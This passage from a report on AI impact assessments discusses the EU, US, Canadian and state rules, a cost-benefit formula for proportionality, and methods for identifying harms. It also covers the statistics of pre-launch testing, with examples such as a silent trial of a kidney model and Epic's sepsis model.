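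These duties are not compulsory yet. Article 27 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendment to the Act moved the date to 2 December 2027. European Parliament Research cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. In its 2025 proposal for the amendment, the European Commission argued that such delays could significantly increase compliance costs.

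That argument is stronger for providers than for deployers, because a provider that follows the standards is legally presumed to comply with the Act. A welfare office doesn't need a technical standard to describe its claimants or its complaints procedure. But it does need the provider's information about risks, and providers' duty to supply that information moved to the same date. The delay gives public bodies 16 more months in which they can start using high-risk systems without an Article 27 assessment.

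### The United States

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It has a single upper tier, "high-impact" AI. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume are high-impact unless they justify a different conclusion in writing.

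The US "principal basis" test is more open to dispute than the Canadian and EU tests, which can cover a system that only supports a human's decision. A US agency could argue that a fraud flag only prompts an investigation and that its officials decide on the evidence they gather.

For high-impact systems, M-25-21 sets out minimum practices:

- testing before deployment;
- a written impact assessment;
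- continued monitoring;
- training for the people who operate the system;
- human oversight;
- a way for people to appeal;
- consultation with users and the public.

The impact assessment covers the expected benefits, the quality of the data, the possible effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and plans for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not build the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk. Agencies had a year to put the practices in place, and the memorandum requires them to stop using high-impact systems that don't comply.

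An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding that the practice would make people less safe or less protected overall, or that it would be an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The first ground is a reasonable exception, but the second sets no limit on how harmful the system may be, so an agency could skip testing a dangerous system because it badly needs the system. The officer must record the reasons, report the waiver to the budget office and review it regularly. M-25-21 also exempts some small pilots, whereas Canada's directive covers any pilot that affects real clients.

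State rules extend to private companies. In July 2025, California's privacy regulator approved regulations on automated decisions, which took effect in January 2026. A business must assess the risks before it uses automated technology for a significant decision about somebody's job, housing, education, healthcare or finances. Businesses that were already doing so when the rules took effect have until the end of 2027 to complete the assessment. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy outweigh its benefits, which is a more demanding test than Article 27's list of what an assessment must describe.

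California's rules on automated decisions cover only technology that processes personal information to "replace human decision making or substantially replace human decision making" (as quoted in Wagner 2025). A business can take a tool outside the rules by having a person decide, as long as that person understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to reach a different conclusion. In the EU, adding a human reviewer wouldn't change the tool's classification.

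Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. As enacted, it would require deployers to assess a high-risk system every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification, focusing on discrimination in areas such as employment, lending, housing and healthcare. It exempts some businesses with fewer than 50 employees. In August 2025 legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite the law, so the 2024 text is not a reliable guide to what Colorado companies must do now.

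### When an assessment is worth its cost

A simple formula captures the idea behind proportionality. An assessment is worth doing if

p × L × d > C

where p is the probability that the system would cause a harm, L is the size of that harm in money, d is the probability that the assessment would avert it, and C is the cost of the assessment. The product on the left is the loss that the assessment can be expected to prevent.

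When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, its explanatory memorandum estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system that costs about €170,000 to supply. Checking compliance could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, and human oversight would cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. The total for the first year is €14,000 to €22,500. This excludes the fundamental rights impact assessment, which wasn't in the proposal, but it gives a rough price for a full set of duties.

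One hypothetical system suggests time slots for a library's reading room. Another scores 100,000 benefit applications a year and could have a flaw that makes officials wrongly refuse 500 people an average of €2,000 each.

| | Library booking tool | Benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm (p) | 20% | 10% |
| Size of harm (L) | €5,000 | €1,000,000 |
| Chance of averting it (d) | 30% | 30% |
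| Expected loss prevented (p × L × d) | €300 | €30,000 |

The full set of duties would waste the library's money, because even an assessment certain to avert the harm would be worth only p × L, or €1,000. A two-hour check costing €100 would still be worthwhile. For the benefits model, the full set is worth its cost even at the top of the Commission's range, but only slightly. If d were 20 per cent instead of 30, the expected benefit would fall to €20,000, and whether the full set was worthwhile would depend on which end of the cost range was right.

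The least reliable number in the calculation is usually d, because an averted harm leaves little trace. An agency can estimate L from the size of its payments and p from its experience with similar systems.

The formula also applies to each additional duty. Suppose a second expert would raise d for the benefits model from 30 to 35 per cent. The improvement would be worth €5,000, so an agency shouldn't pay the expert €10,000. If the same model scored a million applications, L would be ten times as large and the second expert would be worth €50,000. This is a good reason to reserve the second review for the top tier, as Canada does.

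C is easy to underestimate. At €30 an hour, the Commission's upper figure for human oversight would pay for about 267 hours a year, or 3,200 five-minute reviews. That may be enough for a small office, but not for a national benefits agency. Delay also costs money. Canada's guide to peer review suggests allowing one to three months. Unless the team does other work on the system in the meantime, a three-month wait for a system that would save €20,000 a month would cost €60,000, more than everything else in the example.

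The process is also circular, because an agency needs p and L to decide how closely to examine a system but often learns them only by examining it. With tiers, the agency can start with a quick check, such as a questionnaire or a list of uses, and require closer scrutiny only if the result is worrying. This saves a lot of effort on harmless systems, provided the first check is right.

### Objections to proportionality

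Sharp steps between tiers give teams a reason to score their systems too low. In Canada, a team within a point or two of Level III will be tempted to choose the lower-scoring of two defensible answers. Published scores could show whether teams do this. Economists detect some kinds of tax avoidance by looking for incomes that bunch just below a tax threshold, and impact scores could bunch just below 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The 22 assessments that Kaye counted in 2024 are too few to show a clear pattern.

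Outside review is a partial remedy. According to the Government of Canada, a peer reviewer should first confirm the impact level, and should not continue until the department has dealt with any discrepancy that would require a new assessment. Level I systems don't get this check, but the Treasury Board could send a random sample of them to reviewers, which would give every team some reason to answer carefully. Extending notice, training and approval to Level I also helps, because a department now avoids fewer duties by staying at that level.

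Another objection is that tiers based on how badly a system could affect one person miss small harms to very many people. Suppose a faulty calculation could underpay three million people by €4 each, a total of €12 million. If the fault had a 5 per cent chance of occurring and an assessment had a 30 per cent chance of catching it, the assessment would be worth €180,000, six times as much as the one for the benefits model. Yet a €4 loss would count as "little to no impact" under Canada's description of Level I.

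The formula handles this case well, since L can include everyone affected, but the way rules set tiers is a problem. The Government of Canada suggests that departments may want to update an assessment more often if a system affects a large number of clients, but this advice is only about timing and doesn't add an outside reviewer. A rule could put any system in a higher tier once its possible total loss passed a set amount. However, three million people losing €4 each is the same total loss as 600 people losing €20,000 each, and most people would consider the second outcome far worse. A sensible rule would count the total but give extra weight to losses that are large for the person who bears them.

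Weighting would also help reduce a bias against poor people. Wrongly withholding €200 could make a benefit claimant miss rent, while a wealthy investor might not notice the loss. If assessors count only euros, they will focus on systems that handle large sums, and those systems tend to serve people who can absorb a mistake.

The most serious objection to proportionality is that rights shouldn't be traded against cost at all. If an agency refuses people a benefit because of their race, the wrong is just as serious when the payments are small or a check would have been expensive. Defenders of proportionality can answer that the formula determines how hard to look for violations and doesn't permit any. Police forces and food inspectors also have limited budgets, but that doesn't make crime or unsafe food acceptable. Still, less scrutiny means more violations go unnoticed, and the savings rarely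 go to the people harmed.

Some checks should therefore apply regardless of the formula's result. Even at Level I, Canada requires departments to test for bias and give people the right to challenge a decision. Article 27 likewise does not exempt public bodies that find the assessment too expensive. M-25-21 is weaker in this respect because its waivers can remove a minimum practice altogether. Beyond such a minimum, the formula is a reasonable guide to how much more to spend.

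"Proportionality" has a stricter meaning in European human rights law. A government may limit a right only if it has a legitimate aim, the limit is necessary to achieve that aim, and the essence of the right survives. Saving money on scrutiny doesn't satisfy that test. A benefits agency could spend far more on its assessment than the formula recommends and still have to abandon the system if a less intrusive way of finding fraud would work as well.

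## How possible harms are identified before use

Article 27 requires deployers to describe the specific harms a system could cause, but it gives no method for finding them. Assessors usually start with a description of the system, go through a list of rights or harms, and imagine how things could go wrong. Some also consult the people affected or ask a language model for ideas. A harm that nobody thinks of at this stage will probably go untested and unmitigated.

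### Describing the system and the people it affects

The description of the system covers its purpose, its data, the people who act on its output and the people it could affect. Assessors mostly look for harm in the places the description mentions, so omissions matter. If it leaves out the officials who check the cases a fraud model flags, nobody is likely to ask whether those officials have enough time.

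Some organisations struggle even to decide what they are assessing. In 2023 Utrecht University and Rijks ICT Gilde, a Dutch government IT group, tried out the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) on 15 algorithms. FRAIA is a set of questions for a team to discuss. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports that some organisations couldn't tell whether their technology counted as an algorithm, or whether it affected anyone's rights. Some hadn't decided who would use the finished document or for what decision. Outside developers helped by explaining how the algorithms worked, but several said the sessions took a lot of time, which they would have to charge to the client.

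In a large company, there may be no team that knows the whole system. For *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) analysed 107 assessments at an audio-streaming company and interviewed eight of its staff. The teams' systems handled recommendations, personalisation and subscriptions, and many depended on each other. Teams reported that they could miss harms because they didn't always see the full chain. For example, if one team's model mislabels a singer's genre, another team's system might rarely recommend that singer, without either team knowing why.

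Data protection assessments have similar gaps when outside companies process the data. *Illuminating the DPIA Blackbox* (Hansen, Runge and colleagues, 2026) analyses 29 survey responses from people who carry out data protection impact assessments (DPIAs). Asked for up to three main challenges, 79 per cent named the complexity of the data processing. Most requested information from outside processors, but only 38 per cent involved third parties in describing the process. The sample is small and came largely through professional networks, so organisations less interested in data protection may do worse.

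### Lists of rights and harms

Assessors who work from a list of rights or types of harm check whether the system could affect each one, while those without a list tend to stick to the risks they already know. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, drew on 38 interviews with providers, deployers and experts in five countries. None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection and on technical, legal and business risks, and some also checked for bias. Nobody interviewed about education mentioned the right to education, and nobody interviewed about law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence.

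The interviews covered five fields, so each of those findings rests on only a few people, and the AI Act's duties did not yet apply. Still, these rights are not obscure, and a list that included them would at least have prompted people to consider them.

A classroom experiment gives some idea of how much a list can influence people. In March 2023, Johnson and Heidari (2023) put 38 students into teams of three or four for *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*. Each team completed one of three templates: Canada's questionnaire, one from the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft's. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot as a general-purpose product, and half assessed it as a tool for interviewing job applicants. The students played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a representative of the users.

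Afterwards, half the students chose a different value, such as fairness or safety, as the most urgent one for their product. Some named harms that no student had listed beforehand, including job losses. All five students who listed stereotyping among their top concerns had used Microsoft's template, which explicitly prompted them to consider it. Several who had used the US template worried about children, and only that template included a question about them.

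Johnson and Heidari did not include a group that discussed the chatbot without a template, so an hour of discussion alone might have changed many of the students' views in the same way. Discussion alone explains the concerns about stereotyping and children less well, because those concerns followed the wording of the templates. Whoever writes a template therefore has a lot of influence over which harms come up. The experiment can't show whether the students' new priorities were better than their old ones.

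The students also complained that the templates used vague terms, contained questions that didn't fit their product and left out some types of harm. Canada's questionnaire had no question about accessibility at the time, although the government has since added some. One student wanted to go back through the scored questionnaire and "see what alternative choices would result in a lower score", which a department just above a cut-off has much more reason to do.

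A list of rights can also miss serious problems that don't violate a right. Straatman and colleagues report that in some of the Dutch trials, the teams found no effect on fundamental rights but uncovered ethical problems serious enough that they had to review the case with the people responsible. The questionnaire doesn't automatically catch such problems, so a moderator has to let the discussion go beyond its questions.

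Broader categories of harm leave fewer gaps. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) examined 36 incidents involving AI in education and employment and matched 35 of them to at least one of 14 concerns about the use of personal data. But sorting a harm after it has happened is much easier than predicting it. One of the 14 categories, "ethics", covered nine incidents but would give an assessor little idea of what to look for.

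About two-thirds of the respondents to Hansen and colleagues' survey used an internal list to identify risks, and a similar share used a risk management framework. Lists based on an organisation's own experience tend to leave out risks it has overlooked. Other organisations' assessments could help, but only 7 per cent of respondents said their organisation published its assessment results.

### Scenarios and group discussion

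A scenario describes a listed harm as a sequence of events. Suppose an honest claimant asks for a benefit advance on a Friday, with rent due on Monday. A fraud model flags the request, and the only official who reviews flags is on leave until Wednesday. By the time the official approves the payment, the claimant has missed the rent. The agency could not identify this harm from the model's accuracy figure, because the harm also depends on the staff rota and the date the rent is due. The agency could prevent it by arranging cover for the absent official.

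To build a scenario of how a system could cause harm, assessors need a description of the system, a possible harm, and someone who knows how the office works in practice. The scenario is a chain of events, and assessors can look for ways to interrupt it at any point. But a scenario can be convincing even when its events are unlikely, and a team can spend hours on a dramatic harm while ignoring a more common one. Testing can help establish how likely some of these events are.

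The streaming company's template included a question about "realistic worst case scenarios", and teams answered with specific failures, such as a fraud check that wrongly cancels a genuine subscription, or a feature that builds compilations only for artists with a minimum number of tracks. General-purpose systems are harder to assess this way. In the classroom experiment, students who assessed the general-purpose chatbot could imagine misuse such as deepfakes, but found that parts of the templates didn't apply because nobody had specified who would use the chatbot or for what.

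The results also depend on who takes part. The FRAIA sessions had between three and twenty participants. In some larger groups, a few people led the discussion while the rest only attended. Some organisations invited only the people needed to answer the questions, which left nobody able to challenge the answers. Many assessments probably have this problem, since 45 per cent of respondents to the data protection survey worked in teams of two to four.

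The standard FRAIA format takes five hours, usually spread over two or three days. That was ample for many of the Dutch cases but too short for others, and discussions of data quality or performance often stayed abstract. Participants who had doubted the value of the exercise thought better of it afterwards. However, the organisations had volunteered, the sessions had trained moderators, and the people who ran the sessions also wrote the report. CECU likewise notes that pilots of rights assessments had "optimal conditions", with expert guidance. An overworked council that fills in the form alone may get much less out of it. The Dutch trial also measured what participants thought of the process, not how many real harms they found.

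### Consulting the people affected

People who live with a system's effects know things its builders don't, such as how a week without money affects a household. They may also object to the system's purpose, which the team building it is unlikely to do. Amsterdam, for example, consulted a council of benefit recipients about Smart Check.

Such consultation seems uncommon. In Hansen and colleagues' survey, only five respondents (17 per cent) said their assessment teams included representatives of the people affected, although the UK's data protection regulator recommends seeking those people's views. Some organisations in the Dutch trial questioned what a citizens' panel would add. Ashar and colleagues acknowledge that the streaming company's process didn't directly engage people who may have experienced specific harms.

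People also need to understand what they are commenting on. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested whether a short card explains a system's risks and benefits better than a full report. They recruited 235 people in the US: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each person wrote two emails supporting or opposing imaginary systems, using the card for one and the report for the other. One system recognised supermarket customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in a car park.

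| Group | Email quality out of 5, report | Email quality out of 5, card | Average time, report | Average time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The card did better with every group, and 70 per cent of the public preferred it. Two of the researchers scored the emails without knowing which format the writer had used. Emails scored higher if they covered risks, data, benefits and mitigations, which the card sets out in separate sections, so some of the improvement may come from a layout that suited the scoring. The experiment also tested only how well people used the risks the researchers gave them, and a clearer card won't help anyone find a harm the assessors have missed.

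#### San José

In July 2023 the city council of San José, California, told staff to find out whether object detection could automate enforcement of its 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle that drove periodically through one district. Companies used the images to train their software to detect potholes, illegal dumping and objects blocking bike lanes, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in.

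The city's digital privacy office was already working on an assessment with Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which develops ways for affected communities to take part in assessments. Young and Kneese (2025), who work with the lab, describe the work in *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. Many of the residents they heard from worked for immigrant rights, and the city separately contacted organisations that represent homeless people. Residents feared that the city would use the technology to penalise people living in vehicles instead of helping them find housing. They asked whether the technology was meant for enforcement, safety or access to services, and whether the city was doing enough about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters.

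The city had planned to consider this feedback before using the technology more widely. But in 2024, while the assessment was still under way, *The Guardian* ran a front-page story about the pilot that raised many of the same concerns. The public reacted fiercely, and one campaign group called the project dystopian. City staff said they would reassess it, and the city then dropped its goal of detecting tents and lived-in vehicles and focused on road safety, which residents had named as a priority during the assessment.

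Young and Kneese credit the newspaper with much of the change. Their account is more persuasive because they helped run the assessment and had reason to claim the success for themselves. Nobody can know what the city would have done without the article, since the assessment wasn't finished. But the residents had identified the main danger without the newspaper's help and had suggested the use that the city kept.

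City staff told Young and Kneese that an earlier, public assessment could have answered some of the concerns raised in the article. Young and Kneese now recommend open sessions and early publication of findings, with separate meetings for the people most at risk. They want assessors to report directly to senior decision-makers. They also suggest that assessors work with journalists, which is harder to do because assessors usually need the city's or company's cooperation to see the system.

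### Suggestions from language models

In 2023 and 2024, researchers began building tools that suggest possible harms for developers to consider. AHA! used language models to turn a description of a planned AI system into examples of how its failures could affect different people. Farsight searched for reports of past incidents that resembled the prompt a developer was writing. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a tool that uses details of a product's technology, operation and users to rank past incidents by their relevance to the product.

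Language models have improved so much that early tools are a poor guide to what is possible now. For *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 label AI incidents by the type of harm, who suffered it and who was responsible. On 100 incidents, its agreement with a human was 0.92, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that recognises harms this well could be very useful for checking whether a list of possible harms has obvious gaps.

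Predicting harms is a different task from recognising them. A fair test of prediction would give a model only documents from before a system's launch and compare the harms it predicts with what happened later. The incidents would have to be too recent to appear in the model's training data.

Even a very capable model can't account for local conditions that nobody tells it about. Tools that search past incidents also have the same gaps as the reports they search. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 reported incidents involving children, warns that reports favour sudden, newsworthy harms over slow or private ones. A fraud model that gradually discourages eligible people from claiming might never appear in such a database.

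In a March 2025 survey by Hansen and colleagues, only one of the 29 respondents reported using AI for data protection assessments. The share is probably higher by now. It takes little effort to get AI to suggest possible harms, so the main burden will be the time people spend deciding which ones matter.

### Which harms assessors name and which they miss

Assessors identify privacy problems most reliably, and they identify bias increasingly often. FRA found more awareness of discrimination than in its 2020 study, although this didn't necessarily lead to better assessments. The streaming company's teams noticed that popular artists could crowd out new ones and that listeners in new markets might get worse recommendations because the company had less data about them. The company had trained the teams to look for unfairly distributed opportunities and demeaning portrayals of groups, and much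 of what they found fits those descriptions. The harms that Ashar and colleagues list don't include damage to personal relationships or society as a whole.

Developers also tend to overlook deliberate misuse. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the documents developers publish with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 96 per cent of those sections were exact duplicates. The researchers extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the rest and compared them with 967 risks from academic work and 869 recorded incidents.

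Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety and bias, which accounted for more than half of the harms in the incidents. Academics gave more attention to governance, society and human agency, which accounted for less than 15 per cent. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, and both groups gave them too little attention. Rao and colleagues suggest that these harms are hard to anticipate because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. Newspapers are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a small error in someone's benefits, so the incident database may exaggerate how much both groups overlooked these harms.

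Assessors may not realise how much they miss. Only 17 per cent of respondents to the data protection survey said identifying risks was one of their main challenges, and 58 per cent rated their assessments good or very good. These ratings may be accurate, but respondents who had overlooked a harm would be just as confident in their assessments.

### Comparing predictions with later incidents

None of these studies follows a set of impact assessments to see whether the predicted harms occurred. Rao and colleagues compare broad categories, so they can't tell whether a particular developer foresaw what a particular model did.

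Allmendinger and colleagues matched AI incidents to the risk disclosures that companies listed on US stock markets must make to investors. For 1,901 incidents, they could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
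| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies had disclosed the risk type for 67 per cent of system failures but only 2 per cent of social harms, such as damage to public information or democratic processes. Alphabet's filings, for example, covered the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent.

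The matching was generous, since almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI. Even if a warning about any AI harm counted, 26 per cent of the incidents would have had no warning. But companies write these filings for investors and may leave out a known harm because it doesn't threaten profits. The 50 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how often impact assessments miss harms. Assessors who think mainly about legal and business risks, as many of FRA's interviewees did, could easily overlook harms to society in the same way.

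A direct study would need to measure two things: the share of actual harms that the assessors predicted, and the share of their predictions that came true. Suppose one team lists 40 possible harms and another lists six, and the system goes on to cause five harms. If the long list includes four of them and the short list two, the results are:

| | Long list | Short list |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actual harms predicted | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |
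| Share of predictions that came true | 4/40 = 10% | 2/6 = 33% |

A long list of possible harms is better than a short one if checking a false lead takes little effort and a missed harm is serious. Researchers who counted only the harms caught would always favour longer lists, including ones too long for anyone to act on.

Canada would be a good place to try this, because departments publish their assessments and the 2024 draft of its directive would have them record complaints and unexpected effects. The hardest part would be judging predictions of harms that a department then prevented, because those predictions would look like false alarms. Researchers would also need to know which mitigations the department adopted and whether they worked.

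## What testing before launch can measure

Once assessors have a list of possible harms, they can test for some of them before launch. They run the system on cases whose outcomes they already know, count its errors and put the results in the assessment. How much those results rule out depends on how many cases they tested, where the cases came from and who decided the right answers.

### The main tests

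Developers usually set aside part of their data before training a model, then measure its accuracy on those cases. Without this step, a model could score well by memorising the answers. Overall accuracy can still mislead when what the model is meant to detect is rare. If 3 per cent of benefit claims are fraudulent, a model that never flags a claim is 97 per cent accurate.

Analysts count each kind of error separately for each group of people. For a fraud model, the two main figures are the wrongful-flag rate and the missed-case rate, which is the share of actual fraud the model fails to flag.

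A robustness check changes an input in a way that shouldn't matter and tests whether the output changes. Testers might leave an optional field blank, reword a claimant's letter or put a different name on a job application. They can run these checks on a model alone or on the whole system that uses it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that testing the parts separately misses failures that arise when they interact. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds their recent messages about deadlines, and a separate classifier labels the case a mental health crisis. The employee ends up with a formal report on file, although each part did roughly what its builders intended.

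In a silent trial, the system processes new cases in the place where people will use it, but staff don't see the output. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict whether a child's swollen kidney had a blockage that would need surgery. The researchers measured its performance with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen blocked kidney a higher score than a randomly chosen unblocked one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

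The model's AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images but fell to 0.50 in the silent trial, which covered 523 kidneys in late 2020. The model flagged every kidney, so a team that looked only for missed cases would have found none.

The researchers first suspected that the new patients were too different, since they were younger and more often had blockages on the right side. Adjusting for age and side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting them brought the AUROC back to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored above 0.90 in a second silent trial. The held-out test could not have revealed the problem, because its images came from the same set of files as the training images.

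Hospitals have no agreed way of running these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 in papers published from 2015 to 2025. Most papers reported technical measures such as the AUROC, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was wrong with the patients. Melissa McCradden, who worked on the kidney trial, now leads a project to write guidelines and wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

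A benefits agency could also run this kind of trial by having the model score new claims while officials decide them without seeing the scores. Officials would then look equally hard at claims the model flags and claims it passes, so the agency would get a fairer count of the cases the model misses than in live use. The trial can't show how officials would respond to a flag, because they never see one.

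### What a clean result rules out

Suppose testers run *n* independent cases and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

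p ≈ 3/n

When a test finds no failures in n cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the true failure rate, with 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use this rule when a side effect has not appeared in any trial participant. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which would mean 100 failures a year for an agency that makes 100,000 decisions annually. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a failure.

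The rule applies to each group separately, using that group's own *n*. If only 60 of the 3,000 test cases come from a minority, the limit for that minority is 3/60, or 5 per cent, which is 50 times the limit for the full test set.

The second silent trial of the kidney model shows how easily a team can overlook this. Kwong and colleagues reported that the model caught 100 per cent of blockages in girls, with a confidence interval of 100 to 100 per cent, and they took the results for the various groups as support for the model's safety. But the trial included only six blocked kidneys in girls. The approximation is poor for so few cases, and the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/6), gives an upper limit of 39 per cent on the miss rate. A model that missed 39 per cent of girls' blockages would still have a 5 per cent chance of catching all six.

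Even that calculation is generous, because it treats the kidneys as independent. The 75 blocked kidneys in the trial came from only 28 patients, and researchers learn less from several images of one child than from the same number of images of different children.

The rule also assumes that testers would notice a failure if one occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, advises that when a report lists zero events, readers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them. An agency that counts only successful appeals as failures will miss every wrongly refused claimant who didn't appeal.

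### Comparing groups

Detecting a gap between two groups takes more people than most assessors would guess. Suppose a model wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people in one group and 14 per cent in another. If analysts test *n* honest people from each group, the standard error of the measured gap (its typical random variation) is:

SE = √[(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.14 × 0.86) / n] = √(0.2104 / n)

Analysts usually call a gap statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5 per cent of the time when no real gap exists. They also want a good chance of noticing a real gap, and 80 per cent is a common target, known as 80 per cent power. To get it, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond the 1.96 cut-off, or 2.8 in total. Setting 0.04 equal to 2.8 × SE and solving for *n* gives:

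n = 2.8² × 0.2104 / 0.04² ≈ 1,030

The analysts need 1,030 people in each group who are known to have nothing wrong in their case. If a minority makes up 2 per cent of applicants and 97 per cent of its members are honest, the agency would have to test about 53,000 applicants to find enough. Claimants aged 66 and over made up about 0.1 per cent of DWP's data, so finding enough of them would mean testing more than a million people. A larger comparison group reduces the number needed from the minority, but even if the agency knew the majority's rate exactly, the same formula would still require about 590 honest people from the minority.

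The table shows what testing can measure with smaller and larger samples. The last column assumes a true rate of 10 per cent in the comparison group.

| Honest people tested in each group | Upper limit on a failure rate after no failures | Wrongful-flag rate in the second group needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 25% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 19% |
| 1,030 | 0.29% | 14% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 12% |

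In a test with 100 people in each group, a model could wrongly flag one group at twice the rate of the other, and analysts would probably report no statistically significant difference.

Missed-case rates are even harder to compare, because they cover only people who have the problem the system is meant to detect. If 3 per cent of a group of 1,000 claimants have committed fraud, the group's rate is based on only 30 people.

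As groups get smaller, the uncertainty in a measured gap between them can become larger than the gap itself. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this point the resolution limit, and warns that training methods which penalise every measured gap can make a model less useful by correcting gaps that are only noise.

Some groups are too small for any test result to count as evidence that a system disadvantages them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates that if a system refuses 90 per cent of people overall, a group needs at least 35 members for its disadvantage to be statistically significant, even if all its members are refused. This is because a group of 35 treated like everyone else would have about a 2.5 per cent chance of all being refused, and the chance is higher for smaller groups.

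Splitting people into finer groups also makes it more likely that some test will find a difference where none exists. If analysts run 20 independent tests, one for each group, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, and the model treats all the groups equally, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. They can correct for this by demanding stronger evidence for each group, but then they need even more people to detect a real difference.

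When a group is too small to test, assessors can examine the decision process instead. They might ask whether a data field means something different for that group, such as an address history for people who live on boats. They can also make up as many cases as they like that differ in a single detail, but this only tests the effect of that detail.

When a fairness test finds no gap between groups, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note in *KAISEN*, the gap may be absent, the group may be too small, or the analysts may have examined the wrong features. They tested a diagnostic tool on artificial patient data in which they knew the cause of each gap. The tool identified the cause in all 144 controlled cases. When they set it to examine the wrong data columns, it found the cause in none of 48 cases, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

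### Labels that record past decisions

Collecting more cases reduces random error, but it doesn't correct wrong answers in the records. Suppose officials wrongly refused 50 of 1,000 honest older claimants and recorded them as frauds. A model that flags exactly those 50 will have a measured wrongful-flag rate of zero, but a true rate of 5 per cent. Testing it on more files with the same error would only make the agency more confident in the wrong figure.

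DWP's assessment is open to this problem because it counted a flag as correct whenever an official refused the payment. An agency could estimate the error by having experienced staff re-examine a random sample of cases, including unflagged ones, without seeing the original decision or the model's score. This is expensive, but a few hundred carefully checked cases may be more useful than a huge number of doubtful ones.

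Sometimes the label measures the wrong thing. Roy and colleagues describe an algorithm that US health providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. Its developers used the cost of past care as a stand-in for medical need. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients. Its overall performance figures did not reveal this disparity, since it may have predicted costs accurately.

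### The hospital sepsis model

A well-known example of a misleading label comes from a model for predicting sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of hospital software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's data covered more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

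In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on their own hospital's records from 2018 and 2019, and the AUROC was 0.63. NHLBI, the US health institute that funded the work, reports in *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought* that the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 per cent, although it raised an alert for 18 per cent of all 38,455 hospitalisations. These figures imply a wrongful-flag rate of about 17 per cent among hospitalisations without sepsis.

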